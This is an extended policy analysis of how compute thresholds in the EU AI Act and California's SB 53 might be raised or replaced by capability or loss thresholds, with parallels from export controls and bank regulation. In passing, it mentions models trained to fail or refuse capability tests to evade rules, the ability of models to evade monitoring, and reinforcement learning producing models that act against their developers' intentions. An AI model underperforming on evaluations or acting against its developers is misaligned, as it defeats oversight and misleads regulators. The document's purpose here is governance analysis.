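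They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. They thought 10^25 might have been right when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it, but they expected hundreds of models to exceed it within a few years. They used the word "updating" in their statement, but the problem they described would require a higher threshold, and MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) summarised the statement as a call for an increase.

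Along with changing the number, the chairs wanted a fast and reliable way for developers to contest the presumption, work on capability-based thresholds, and a statement from the Commission that the duties concern only risks specific to the frontier. Elsewhere in their own statement, they asked for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

Most of this package would narrow the rules. A higher threshold and an easier way to contest the presumption would exempt some models, and the statement on frontier risks would reduce the duties that apply to the models still covered. A capability threshold could either exempt models or bring more under the rules. Only the extra staff would clearly add protection. The package could still be a recalibration if a larger staff examined the remaining models much more closely. But the safety unit had about 36 people in August 2026, so a government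 that cites the chairs to support a higher threshold should also say when it will deliver the rest of the package, including the staff.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. Parliament and the member states then normally have three months to object. In July 2025, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September and preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

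Progress has been slow. An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that in April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months.

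The official text of the Act as of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. Judging by Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission's account of its 18 November meeting with member states at the AI Board mentions a review of technological developments but no new threshold. So the threshold almost certainly had not changed by early December 2026. A delegated act adopted in December would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

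Leaving the threshold unchanged is also a choice, because Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to update it when necessary. The threshold dates from 2023. If efficiency tripled every year, someone who wants the threshold to follow a fixed capability can argue that the Commission had let it loosen about 16-fold by spring 2026 (3^2.5 is about 16).

### California's yearly review

California's SB 53 states the purpose of its threshold more clearly. The law sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definition of a frontier model "so that it applies to foundation models at the frontier". It must also check that "frontier developer" applies to developers at the frontier and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced ones. Its first report to the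 legislature is due by 1 January 2027, with further reports due every year after that.

The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass an amendment to change the threshold. This is slower than the EU's procedure, but it makes it less likely that the threshold will be loosened without much notice. In August 2026, California's register of agency reports had no report on file under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

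The law lists five things for the department to take into account:

- definitions in international standards and federal law
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to determine whether the law covers a model or developer
- whether outsiders can verify this

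The last three factors favour a compute threshold over a capability test, since a developer can plan its compute before training. The department must also align its definition with a federal one where this is consistent with the purposes of SB 53, so a future federal law with a higher threshold could put pressure on California to raise its own. None of the five factors requires the department to find out what newly exempt models could do, so it could recommend a higher threshold that was simple, verifiable and in line with federal law without examining them.

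The California Department of Technology's public consultation may also have come too early. The department accepted only comments received before 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic disclosed how little compute it had used for many of its leading models. The department can still use that disclosure, because it has to assess recent evidence.

### A coverage test

Reviewers can check any change in a threshold by taking the models on the market on a single day and listing those the rule covers before and after the change. Raising a threshold can only remove models from the list, so reviewers need to examine only the removed models. If the rule was never meant to cover them, the change is a recalibration. If it was meant to cover some of them, the change is a regression unless another provision still covers those models.

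Counting the models above the old and new thresholds on the same day prevents a misleading comparison. Suppose 12 models exceeded 10^25 in 2024 and 40 exceed 10^26 two years later. A government could announce that it had raised the threshold and more than tripled the number of regulated models. But if 90 models exceed 10^25 on the day of the change, raising the threshold exempts 50 of them from regulation.

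Companies keep their training compute secret, which has made this hard to test, but Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December 2026 allows a partial test. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of that year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP. Many used "considerably less", according to his article as quoted by backslashN.

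The statement does not name the models or give a figure for each one. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Claude Mythos and Claude Fable could be among the exceptions, probably along with Claude Opus 5.5. He thinks the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than 10^26. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects a 10^25 threshold to bring more Claude models under regulation, so many of the models below 10^26 probably exceed 10^25.

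| Models | Covered by a threshold of 10^25? | Covered by a threshold of 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023), about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier | Probably yes for many | No |
| Claude Mythos and Claude Fable | Probably | Perhaps |

Supporters of a higher threshold can fairly count dropping GPT-4 from the list as a success, since the model was far behind the frontier by 2026. Dropping the Claude models is a problem, because a threshold of 10^26 at the end of 2026 would miss some models that had recently been the best in the world. In July 2025 the EU's threshold covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers. The higher threshold would therefore be a regression even for a government that wants to cover only the most advanced models.

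The released models would also be very capable by older standards. If efficiency tripled each year between 2023 and 2026, a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would be equivalent to one trained with about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 2023, which is 135 times what GPT-4 used.

Supporters' best reply is that the largest training runs have grown. If they grow fourfold a year, they grow tenfold in 20 months. A threshold of 10^26 in April 2026 would then be as high relative to the largest runs as 10^25 was in August 2024, when the Act came into force. But this argument assumes that the largest runs reliably produce the most advanced models, and Kaplan's statement suggests that they don't.

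Only a few companies work at the frontier, so a rule that misses several leading models from one of them, Anthropic, has a large gap. Supporters can also point out that Anthropic considers itself more efficient than its competitors, so 10^26 might still cover everyone else's best models. The gap would probably grow, though, as competitors adopted Anthropic's methods.

The workload problem remains if the threshold stays where it is. Epoch AI concludes that any rule based on training compute must either cover a large number of models or raise its threshold over time. Its projections probably understate the number, because public records tend to miss models well behind the frontier.

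Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this either. Suppose an efficient developer trains a frontier model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, while a less efficient one uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP for a weaker model. Any threshold low enough to cover the better model will also cover the weaker one. California's department will face this problem when it tries to fit the definition to models "at the frontier".

### What counts as compute, and other ways in and out

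California counts the compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Its definition does not mention compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU counts. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for training and 4 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data, its total is 1.1 × 10^26 in the EU but could be only 7 × 10^25 in California.

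According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the figures in Kaplan's statement include reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training, so they seem close to California's method. It is unclear whether they include synthetic data. If they don't, some Claude models could exceed 10^26 under the EU's method, and raising the EU's threshold would release fewer Claude models than the table suggests.

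The industry submission also asks the EU to stop counting compute used to generate synthetic data, partly because developers rarely use all the data they generate and cannot easily tell how much compute went into the part they keep. That may be a sensible simplification, but it would move some models below the threshold even if the threshold stayed the same, and raising the threshold to 10^26 as well would exclude even more. A coverage test should therefore compare the models covered under the old threshold and counting method with those covered under the new threshold and counting method.

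California defines a frontier model entirely by compute, so changing the threshold directly changes which models are covered. In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The start-up with a model two years behind the frontier could do this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its tested capabilities, number of users and access to tools.

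A defender of a higher threshold could therefore argue that no dangerous model would escape, since the Commission could still designate it. But the burden of proof would shift. If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, the Commission would have to show that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP was among the most advanced, whereas at present the model's developer has to show that it is not.

That is a large change for a small office. If each designation took three people six months, the unit's 36 people could complete 24 a year if they did nothing else. They would probably also start later, because a model's full capabilities may become clear only after its release, whereas a developer knows its compute beforehand. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups and several researchers warn that the heaviest duties already depend on what developers declare about themselves. They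 ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

If the Commission wants to relieve developers whose models are well behind the frontier, a quicker way to contest the presumption is safer than a higher threshold, because it exempts models one at a time, after someone has looked at their capabilities.

### How the United States raised its limits on computer exports

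The United States faced a similar problem with exports of powerful computers. From the mid-1990s it required a licence to sell countries including China and Russia any computer above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The government raised the limit repeatedly because ordinary computers kept getting faster.

| When | Limit for civilian buyers in these countries (MTOPS) |
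|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years. The government defended the increases on the grounds that computers below each new limit were, or soon would be, widely available. A buyer could get one from another country or link several smaller machines together, so the old limit would have cost American exporters sales without keeping the computing power from anyone.

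In 1997, Congress passed a law requiring the president to justify each increase in a report. The report had to cover whether other countries sold computers between the old and new limits, what military uses those computers could have, and how those uses would affect national security.

The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. In 1998 it reviewed the 1996 increase, for which officials had relied heavily on a study by Stanford researchers. It found that the study lacked evidence that the computers had become uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern might use them. The government had not analyzed the threat itself.

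In 2002 the office criticised the rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS for similar reasons. The president's report focused on availability and did not address the risk that buyers would obtain machines they had struggled to build themselves, or the government's inability to monitor how buyers used many of the exported computers.

The office agreed that the old MTOPS limit had stopped working well, but did not accept this as proof that a much higher one was safe. In 2000 it had called the whole system ineffective because buyers could link uncontrolled computers to exceed the limit, and it wanted a study of alternatives. The government replaced MTOPS with a different measure in 2006.

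The debate in Europe has the same gap. Critics of the 10^25 threshold have given good evidence that it will cover too many models, but very little about what models between 10^25 and 10^26 can do. The 1997 law's three questions would suit the EU with little change: whether comparable models are available without safeguards, what harm the exempted models could do, and how exempting them would affect public safety.

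### The bank threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

In American banking, something went wrong after Congress raised a threshold. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets, requiring them to pass stress tests, hold enough cash and easily sold assets, and plan for their own failure. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, so the standards no longer automatically covered about two dozen banks.

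Supporters had a reasonable case. Many of these banks were ordinary regional lenders whose failure seemed unlikely to endanger the financial system, and even some of Dodd-Frank's defenders thought the $50 billion threshold was too low. Congress kept a safeguard by letting the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, apply stricter standards to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. In 2019 the Federal Reserve used this discretion to write much lighter rules for most of them.

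Silicon Valley Bank had $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and $211 billion two years later. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew about $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

The Federal Reserve reviewed its own role in Silicon Valley Bank's failure in April 2023. It blamed the bank's managers first, then its own supervisors, who had found serious problems but failed to make the bank fix them quickly. It also concluded that the lighter rules and less assertive supervision had contributed. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to meet a full liquidity requirement by holding enough easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The Federal Reserve estimated that the bank would have fallen short of that requirement by about 9% in December 2022 and 17%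 in February 2023. The bank's first stress test under the lighter rules was not due until 2024.

Defenders of the 2018 law reply that stricter rules might not have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test assumed a severe recession with falling interest rates, so it would have missed the main danger. According to the review, tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure, though they would have made the bank more resilient. One failure also can't show that every bank released from the old rules needed them.

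As a safeguard, the Federal Reserve had the power to regulate banks in the released range strictly, but it mostly chose not to. The Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold could also go mostly unused, especially if the threshold rises because the AI Office has too much work.

### How much of a rise needs defending

Raising a threshold is an adjustment to the extent that the increase matches growth in whatever the threshold is meant to track. The US economy grew about 1.4-fold in current dollars between 2010 and 2018, so a $50 billion bank threshold that kept pace would have risen to about $70 billion. Congress raised it fivefold, to $250 billion, or about 3.6 times the level that would have kept pace. The additional increase reflected a decision that larger banks were safe enough for lighter rules.

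| Change | Size of the rise | Growth in what the threshold follows | Factor left to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank threshold, 2010 to 2018 | 5 | 1.4 (US economy) | 3.6 |
| Computer exports, August 2000 to January 2002 | 6.8 | 1.9 (if speed doubled every 18 months) | 3.5 |
| EU rise to 10^26, August 2024 to August 2026, following the largest runs | 10 | 16 (at fourfold growth a year) | None |
| The same EU rise, following a fixed capability | 10 | 1/9 (if efficiency tripled every year) | 90 |

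The last two rows show why people who agree about the facts can still disagree about the EU's threshold. A tenfold rise is less than two years of growth in the largest runs would allow. But keeping the threshold tied to a fixed capability would have meant lowering it to a ninth of its original level, so a tenfold rise leaves it 90 times too high by that standard.

A change with a factor above 1 in the last column may still be a recalibration, because the original number may have been too strict, as many people believed of the $50 billion limit, or defences may have improved. But the government then needs evidence about the cases the rule would no longer cover, which American officials did not provide for the computers. A factor of 1 or less doesn't prove that a change is harmless, since a threshold can keep pace with the largest training runs and still miss the best models.

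The Commission could use the powers it gained in August 2026 to collect that evidence before it acts. It could ask every developer to list its models between 10^25 and 10^26, count their compute by a single method, and have the AI Office evaluate the most capable ones. If none came close to the frontier or had dangerous abilities, a higher threshold would be a justified update. If some did, the Commission could designate them on the day the new threshold took effect, so the rules would still cover them. It would also have to watch for new models in the same range.

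Based on what was public in December 2026, raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 without these steps would be a regression. A government that wants to cover a fixed level of capability would need to lower the threshold, and one that wants to cover only the most advanced models would miss some of them at 10^26. Keeping 10^25 spreads a small staff over more models each year, but the Commission can ease that strain by hiring people and by exempting harmless models individually.

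## Replacing a compute threshold with a capability threshold

A government could replace its compute threshold with a capability threshold, so that the law covers a model because of its test scores, however much compute went into it. The experts who chaired the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice asked for work toward such thresholds. Switching to one is harder to judge than raising a compute threshold, because nobody can say whether 140 points on a capability index is above or below 10^25 FLOP.

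### What a count of training compute leaves out

Developers now have several ways to add capability that barely increase the training compute count. One is reinforcement learning, where an operation can add more capability than it would in pre-training, although the EU and California count the two equally.

A developer can also distill a large model by training a small one on its output. This might take 10^23 FLOP and yield much of the ability that took 10^26 FLOP to create. The EU's count includes the compute used to generate the training data, but even that total would usually be a tiny fraction of what the large model took to train.

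A count of training compute excludes the compute used to run the model. Suppose a model breaks into a certain network in 10% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, running it 20 times raises the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, without changing its training compute.

Bommasani and colleagues add that training compute predicts risk poorly because it ignores how developers distribute a model and how widely people adopt it. A capability threshold would not fix that, since it also ignores how many people use the model.

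### Three candidate measures

Tests of dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring what lawmakers worry about. Testers might ask a model to attack a simulated company network or to help plan the production of a virus. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written with the Californian and EU rules in mind, covers cyber offence, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A law could cover any model that passes a set threshold in one of these areas. But the results depend on the tools and time that testers give the model, and tests can't reveal dangers nobody thought to test for. Tests also go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

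A combined index turns many tests into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses nearly 40 benchmarks (standard tests), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. Its method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the one exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D on the same scale. A benchmark also has a slope, a, which describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

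score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and a computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50% on it, and a model at 150 should score 73%. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and the same slope, the model at 150 should score 27%. Another model tested only on the harder benchmark that scored 27% would also be rated 150, so the two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

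Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* measures general ability, so a specialised biology model that can't write code would score low however dangerous it was. Epoch calls the index an early attempt and lists better like-for-like comparison of benchmark scores among the remaining work.

The third candidate, pretraining loss, measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Testers take text the model has not seen and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They record the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over n tokens the loss is

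L = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + ... + ln pn)/n

and a lower figure is better. A loss of 0.9 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. Researchers also call this figure log-perplexity.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by loss and use loss in shared safety standards. Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. This was a suggestion for the industry, but a law could use the same measure.

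Pachocki also published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

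Loss has an advantage over compute as a legal unit. If a developer finds a way to pre-train an equally good model with a third of the compute, a loss threshold would still cover the model because its loss would be the same.

Loss reflects almost nothing that happens after pre-training. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 scores 26 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI.

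Loss is also hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) says that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their models have losses per token of 0.90 and 0.69, and the second appears to have reached the range that worries Pachocki. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would solve this if everyone used the same text.

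### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but has three drawbacks as a limit.

The first is that loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. These are the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary:

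| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

The Claude losses come from Anthropic's own code, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's. Among OpenAI's models, a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher.

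Anthropic chose the index, and its version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the research group. But the public scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* show the same pattern. GPT-4.5 scores 137.2 and o3 scores 146.8, and their uncertainty ranges do not overlap.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, by changing its training or the format of the test. The third is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning exercises contributed to recent incidents, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure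 and add others for overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of the size of the first objection. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, adjusted for differences in tokens, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. About half of the progress (35% to 75%) would therefore have continued under a fixed limit on loss. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over neatly to closed models, especially if a limit made companies put more effort into later training.

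A fixed loss threshold therefore loosens over time, as a fixed compute threshold does. At 6.9 points a year, a model just outside the rule in three years would score about 21 points higher than one just outside it today, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

### Running both rules on the same models

Reviewers can compare a compute threshold with a capability threshold, despite their different units, by applying both to the same past models. They can then check which models the new rule adds and drops, as they would for a raised compute threshold.

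Suppose a government replaces a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with an ECI score of 140. The scores below are Epoch AI's from the end of 2025. Where developers have published a model's size and the amount of training data, the compute figure is a pre-training estimate based on six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score (uncertainty range) | Effect of the switch |
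|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 125.8 (114.6–132.7) | Lost |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 127.7 (114.7–131.0) | Lost |
| GPT-4.5 | Unpublished, almost certainly above 10^25 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) | Lost |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 139.3 (135.2–141.2) | Still outside, narrowly |
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10^24 | 140.4 (136.4–142.4) | Gained, narrowly |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 (142.0–147.8) | Gained |
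| o3 | Unpublished, probably above 10^25 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) | Kept |

Neither list contains the other, so set inclusion can't rank the two scopes. But the models that the switch adds are more capable than the ones it drops. If the law is meant to cover capable models, the switch serves that purpose better on this evidence, unless a dropped model has a dangerous ability that the index doesn't detect. Reviewers should test the dropped models for dangerous capabilities before they call the new threshold stronger.

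In the same table, a threshold of 125 is low enough to cover all seven models, so the new rule would drop none that the old one covered and would be clearly wider. It would also cover Phi-4, a Microsoft model with a score of 130.8 that fits on a single good graphics card. If reviewers agree that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 no longer need supervision, a threshold of 137 would keep GPT-4.5 and add all three Chinese models.

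DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 are too close to 140 for the index to place them reliably above or below it, so the law has to specify which figure counts. If it uses the top of the uncertainty range, it covers both models, along with many others that have wide ranges because they have had few tests. This would give developers a useful incentive to submit to more tests, since doing so could get them out of the rules.

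Comparing the two thresholds on a single date also misses how the set of models each one covers will change. GPT-4 was the world's leading model in March 2023, and 21 months later the much smaller Phi-4 outscored it. A fixed capability threshold covers more and cheaper models every year, while a fixed compute threshold leaves out increasingly capable ones. Even if both cover the same models at first, the capability threshold may be much stricter three years later, so reviewers should repeat the comparison with models from several years.

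### Evasion and advance notice

Bommasani and colleagues recommend asking when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The four measures do well on different questions.

| Measure | When the developer knows | How it could evade the rule | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Distil a larger model, or rely on computation at the time of use | Records from data centres |
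| Dangerous-capability tests | After training | Train the model to fail or refuse | Access to the model, ideally without its safeguards |
| Combined index | After training and many tests | Do badly on benchmarks that count | Access to the model |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly before training, exactly after pre-training | Make predictions worse in ways that do not matter | Access to the model as it was before later training |

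A capability threshold would give some companies a reason to want low scores, though they normally want high ones. Loss is especially easy to worsen without making a model less capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could be arbitrarily capable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests including private benchmarks in an index and letting third parties test companies' internal models. A developer that has not seen the questions will find it harder to train a model to fail only those.

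Training compute is easier to define than capability but not much easier to verify. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the existing rules rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Switching to capability tests that a regulator can repeat might therefore improve enforcement even if the rules covered the same models.

The strongest argument for a compute threshold is that it gives advance notice. A capability score that arrives after training can't prompt a developer to protect the model from theft during training. Testing only at release also misses models that a developer is using internally. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the last is well ahead of its best public model. A rule that required testing only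 at release would not yet cover any of the three.

A law could reduce this uncertainty by presuming that a model is covered if its developer's previous model was, or if the developer's own forecast puts it within a few points of the threshold. A company's first dangerous model could still come as a surprise. If the old law imposed duties during training and the new one starts them after a test, reviewers should record the delay as a loss, even if the new law covers more models.

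### Whether compute still works as a first filter

Some critics would drop compute thresholds altogether. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in April 2024, argues that companies already try to reduce compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to. If governments raise the threshold with the frontier, smaller companies soon reach the same capability outside the rules, but a fixed threshold eventually covers much of the industry.

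The point about efficiency has held up well, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. But it is mainly an argument against using a high compute threshold to identify the most dangerous models. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be used alone and may work best as an easy first screen. The threshold for a screen can be much lower than a final threshold, because a harmless model that exceeds it only needs some testing.

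Whether a combined rule can add models or remove them depends on whether it joins the two thresholds with "and" or "or". Suppose the old law covers every model above 10^25 FLOP. A new law that covers models above 10^25 FLOP and scoring above 140 can only remove models from coverage, and in the table it covers only o3. If the new law instead covers models that meet either threshold, it can only add models. Both versions "combine compute with capability", but a reviewer can tell them apart from the wording, without measuring any models.

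A government that wants the first version has to lower the compute figure to avoid large losses. With a screen at 10^24 and a score of 137, the law would cover GPT-4.5, o3 and all three Chinese models, and would not require testing for Phi-4. Distilled models could still fall below the screen, but the law could separately cover any model distilled from a covered one until tests clear it.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes keeping compute as the unit but counting all the compute a company uses to improve capabilities. The proposal is meant to slow AI development, but it could also serve as a screen. A company could not avoid it by splitting its work among many small models. However, regulators would have to decide which work counts, and a small company that copied a larger one's methods might still fall below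 the threshold.

Compute still works as a low first screen, at least for models trained from scratch, but no longer as the only test of which models are dangerous. The order in which a government makes the change also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026 specifies the override of state laws far more fully than its measurement methods and threshold definitions. If a government repealed a compute threshold now and promised to define a capability threshold later, its policy would be weaker in the meantime. It could avoid that by keeping the old threshold until regulators had run the new one alongside it for about a year and published a list of the models that the two classified differently.

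## Expert panels that judge the direction of change

The dominance rule cannot rank a policy that gains on one dimension and loses on another, and a weighted score requires someone to choose the weights. A panel of experts can sometimes judge such cases by estimating how large the gains and losses are. For example, if a law replaces developers' own tests with a yearly outside audit, people who have run both can estimate how many dangerous abilities each would detect. They can then judge whether the change is a gain or a loss, even though neither duty includes the other.

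A panel can't settle which purposes matter more. Its members might agree that an amendment makes a catastrophe slightly less likely and unfair hiring decisions much more common. Whether the policy is stronger then depends on how much a country cares about each, and knowing how AI models work doesn't give experts a special right to decide that. A government or parliament should make that political choice before the panel starts work.

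Panels already review national policies on banking, money laundering and climate change, and their mandates differ a good deal.

### How the Basel Committee grades bank rules

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets minimum standards for banks that operate internationally. Since 2012 it has organised reviews in which experts from some member countries check another member's rules against these standards. The committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) limits the reviews to the rules themselves, so reviewers don't check whether banks obey them or whether supervisors enforce them well.

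The country first assesses itself. One reviewer then goes through its rules and lists everything that might fall short of the standard, and a second removes differences in wording that would have no practical effect. For the remaining gaps, the team collects data from a sample of banks, which normally hold at least 60% of the relevant banking assets, and calculates how much each gap changes the banks' reported ratios. Some gaps can't be quantified, such as a missing rule on how a bank supervises its risk models, so the team judges them by how many banks and how much business they affect. The team also considers gaps that could become important within three years.

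The country is graded compliant, largely compliant, partially non-compliant or non-compliant, depending on whether its gaps together have no, limited, significant or severe impact on financial stability or fair competition between countries. Rules stricter than the standard cannot make up for gaps elsewhere, and the overall grade is normally no more than one step above the worst grade for any component.

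Reviewers also record a gap if a country gives banks longer to comply than the standard allows. A country that has not published its final rules by a set date gets the lowest grade until it does.

This model's main weakness for judging direction is that it compares a country's rules with a fixed minimum. A country whose rules go well beyond the minimum could cut them back to it and remain "compliant". A panel on AI policy would have to use the country's own earlier policy as the baseline.

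The reviews have covered standards including those on capital, liquidity and large exposures, and new rounds on leverage and risk weights began in 2025, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP* page. Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reports that the United Kingdom received the second-highest grade, "largely compliant", on two standards in December 2025. So reviewers do find fault with major financial centres, though the grade's name is mild. The third grade was called "materially non-compliant" until October 2025, when the committee changed "materially" to "partially" for clarity, according to a note on the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2022). The new name also sounds milder.

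### Separate grades for the law and its results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In its mutual evaluations, a team of usually five or six experts, mostly from other member countries, examines a country's laws and visits its authorities.

Under the methodology in FATF (2022), the team grades the law and its results separately. It grades the law as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant with each of 40 recommendations. It also grades how far the country achieves 11 outcomes, such as confiscating the proceeds of crime. The grades for outcomes are high, substantial, moderate and low, according to MemberCheck, which sells compliance software.

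A country that has an excellent confiscation law but confiscates almost nothing would do well on one scale and badly on the other. New York City's law on hiring tools is strict but poorly enforced, so it would probably get a similar pair of grades. Averaging the grades would make it look like a mediocre law with decent enforcement, a problem that needs a different remedy.

The evaluators use judgement instead of counting how many requirements a country meets. One serious deficiency can justify the lowest grade for a recommendation even if the country meets every other criterion. The country also has to show that its system is effective, and if it supplies no evidence, evaluators "can only conclude that the system is not effective".

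The FATF counts only measures in force by the end of the evaluation team's visit, so its evaluators would miss the repeal of a duty that had not yet taken effect. Between evaluations, however, other experts write follow-up reports. Under the procedures in FATF (2022), these also cover any area where a country's legal compliance has diminished, which comes closer to judging the direction of change than anything in the Basel reviews.

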